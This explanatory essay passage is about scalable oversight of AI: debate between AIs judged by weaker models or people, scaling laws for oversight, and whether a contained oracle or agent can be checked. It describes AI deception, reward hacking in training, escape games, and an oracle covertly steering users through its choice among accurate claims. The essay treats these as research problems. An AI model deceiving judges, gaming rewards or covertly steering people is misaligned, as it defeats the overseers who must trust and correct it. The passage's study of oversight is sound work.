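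Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could catch a much stronger liar. Suppose one of two AIs gives a false figure for the number of primes up to a million. It must also give a figure for each half of the range. If the total is false and the two figures add up to it, at least one of them is false too, and the other AI points to it. The first AI then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

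In complexity theory, a judge who can check only one AI's answer can settle problems in NP, while a judge of an ideal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, including who is winning in a board game with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues use the example of Go, where a novice can't tell whether a superhuman program's move is good. But a second copy of the program can reply to the move, and the two can play to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score.

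The same would work in chess, where even a beginner can see a checkmate. But a bad move will look good if the second program misses the refutation, as in Alice's test of a faulty program.

The honest side may also need far too much computing power to find the refutation. The original theory allowed it an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

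In the LessWrong exercise with an honest and a deceptive chess AI, one reader chose the losing move because he never asked the honest AI about the line that mattered. Under the rules of debate, the honest AI would have had a reason to raise that line unasked. The reader would still have had to judge the position at the end of it, because the exercise used arguments instead of playing the game out. Most debates can't be played out to an equivalent of checkmate. A debate about tax policy, for example, has no final position that everyone would recognise as a win.

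### How well debate has worked

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine kinds of question, with weaker language models as judges. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with giving the judge no help, debate was clearly better when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise the benefit was small or absent.

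When the consultant could choose which answer to defend, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. So is a chess player with one engine, though an honest engine is right far more than half the time.

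Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability grows in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They then related these ratings to the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, their rough measure of general ability. The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points above the original overseer.

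| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 80% of the time give the chain only a 64% chance of success.

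Encouragingly, more capable models were better judges on the main set of debate questions but weren't better at winning as debaters. Engels and colleagues caution that they only told the models to act as opponents and didn't train them to deceive. They also assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate against the judge.

The best recent evidence on human judges is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the people who read debates started well below chance, so they had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only 9 points, which could easily be due to chance because the groups,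 judging by the percentages, probably had roughly 90 and 80 people. In another experiment, a group vote weighted by the judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

People judging a debate may also reward manipulative arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 369 people judged detective mysteries. Manipulative styles of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

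A critic helps an AI judge only under certain conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the first Deception Chess game shows why the critic's skill matters, because an honest adviser missed a refutation.

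Debate can also improve training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model judging the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length. The limit also kept it from explaining complicated errors.

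### Could statistics reveal an oracle that steers its users?

Kenneth Regan's model detects a hidden adviser from its effect on a player's moves. In principle, investigators could look for a similar effect on people who openly consult an oracle. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the comparison in this table is inferred from what the chess method requires.

| What the method needs | Chess | Policy advice | Research advice |
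|---|---|---|---|
| A model of unaided choice | Games by unassisted players at every level | Few comparable officials, and perhaps soon none who decide without AI | Past work, though tools and methods change quickly |
| Many comparable decisions | About 30 in each game | A few a year, under different conditions | Many in programming, few about what to study |
| An agreed score | An engine's evaluation | None, because people disagree about the goals | Available for proofs and software tests, but not for the value of a project |

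Investigators would also need to know which choices the oracle was steering people toward. Chess officials can run the engine that a cheat probably used and see which moves it recommends, but nobody has a similar list of the choices a hostile oracle secretly favors. Strong influence wouldn't prove bad intent either, since good advice also changes decisions.

Suppose officials would pick each of two suppliers half the time without advice. An oracle secretly decides one choice in ten in favour of supplier A, which raises A's share from 50% to 55%. After N decisions, A's expected excess is 0.05 × N and the standard deviation is about 0.5 × √N, so the average z-score is 0.1 × √N. Reaching 5, the threshold that FIDE uses for in-person chess, takes 2,500 decisions, or 125 years at 20 decisions a year. If investigators didn't suspect supplier A in advance, they would have to test many possible patterns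 and need even more data.

The prospects are better for decisions that many people make, such as prescribing a common drug. A health service could withhold the oracle's advice in a random 5% of cases and compare what doctors prescribe with and without it. The comparison would show how the advice changed their decisions, and patients' results could then show whether the change was good. Erasures in the counterfactual design could serve the same purpose, because they leave people to decide without the oracle.

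An oracle could still steer its users without giving a single wrong answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that a debater can keep making claims accurate enough to win while using its choice among them to convey something else. It can convey a tiny amount in each round, which adds up over many rounds. A chess adviser has similar freedom when two moves are equally good. It could always choose the one that leads to blocked positions, and a test based on the engine's evaluations would not detect this.

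### How a chess engine differs from a general oracle

Four differences make chess engines safer advisers than a general oracle would be. The most important is that an engine has no aim beyond the game. Twenty years of safe use therefore provide good evidence about accidental errors but almost no evidence about deception.

Errors in chess also show up quickly. A player who follows a bad recommendation usually knows within hours that the game is lost, even if it takes longer to find out which move lost it. Advice about a pension system might take 30 years to fail, and by then people would have followed thousands of other answers. The experiments with consistently wrong advisers suggest that people need feedback to learn to distrust them.

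A lost game is also recoverable. The player can start another, so a policy of following the engine only has to work well on average. By the threshold rule, an oracle that is 98% likely to be friendly is worth following if the worst a wrong answer can do is lose a game, but not if it could kill millions of people.

Finally, chess is a closed system. Every move is on the board, and an engine can't change the rules or bribe the arbiter. By contrast, people who use a general oracle may not know what kinds of harm to look for. An answer about a new material could be correct in every detail and still help someone build a weapon.

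In one respect, a general oracle could be easier to check than a chess engine, because it could supply formal proofs of its mathematical answers, while middlegame moves almost never have such proofs. A cheap experiment can also settle some scientific claims. An oracle restricted to questions like these would be much safer than one that gave advice on anything, but people would have to make most political and personal decisions without its help.

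### Whether a contained oracle would be enough

Even a perfectly contained oracle wouldn't stop another organisation from building an uncontained AI. The oracle's owners could also use its correct answers to do harm. Critics of the oracle approach therefore object that much of the published work is about whether containment is possible, as though containment would make the future safe.

Defenders reply that researchers in the field understand this, and that an oracle would be a temporary tool. If one careful group had the only oracle for six months, it might use that time to learn how to build a safe AI that didn't need containment. The plan depends on the group having a lead over its rivals, and on the oracle giving good answers about AI safety, which are much harder to verify than a proof. A hostile oracle would have a strong reason to give bad advice on that subject.

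In 2026, people mostly use the leading AI systems as agents, which write and run code, operate other software and work for hours without waiting for a person to approve each step. This makes the plan harder to carry out, because an oracle is safer only if somebody considers its answer before anything happens. An agent that asks for approval makes its user an advisee again, but with far more advice to judge. If a task takes 500 steps and the user spends a minute on each, checking takes more than eight hours.

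*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. It also finds no documented case of a leading developer using methods such as debate in production.

Overruling a much stronger chess engine usually makes the play worse, which suggests why people are giving up the oracle's main safeguard, a person who decides whether to act on its advice. A company whose staff approve each of an AI's decisions will be slower than a competitor that lets the AI act, and if the AI is honest and more capable than the staff, the company's results may also be worse. Developers could still require human approval for the few decisions where a delay would do little harm and a mistake could be permanent, such as whether to manufacture a new virus for research.
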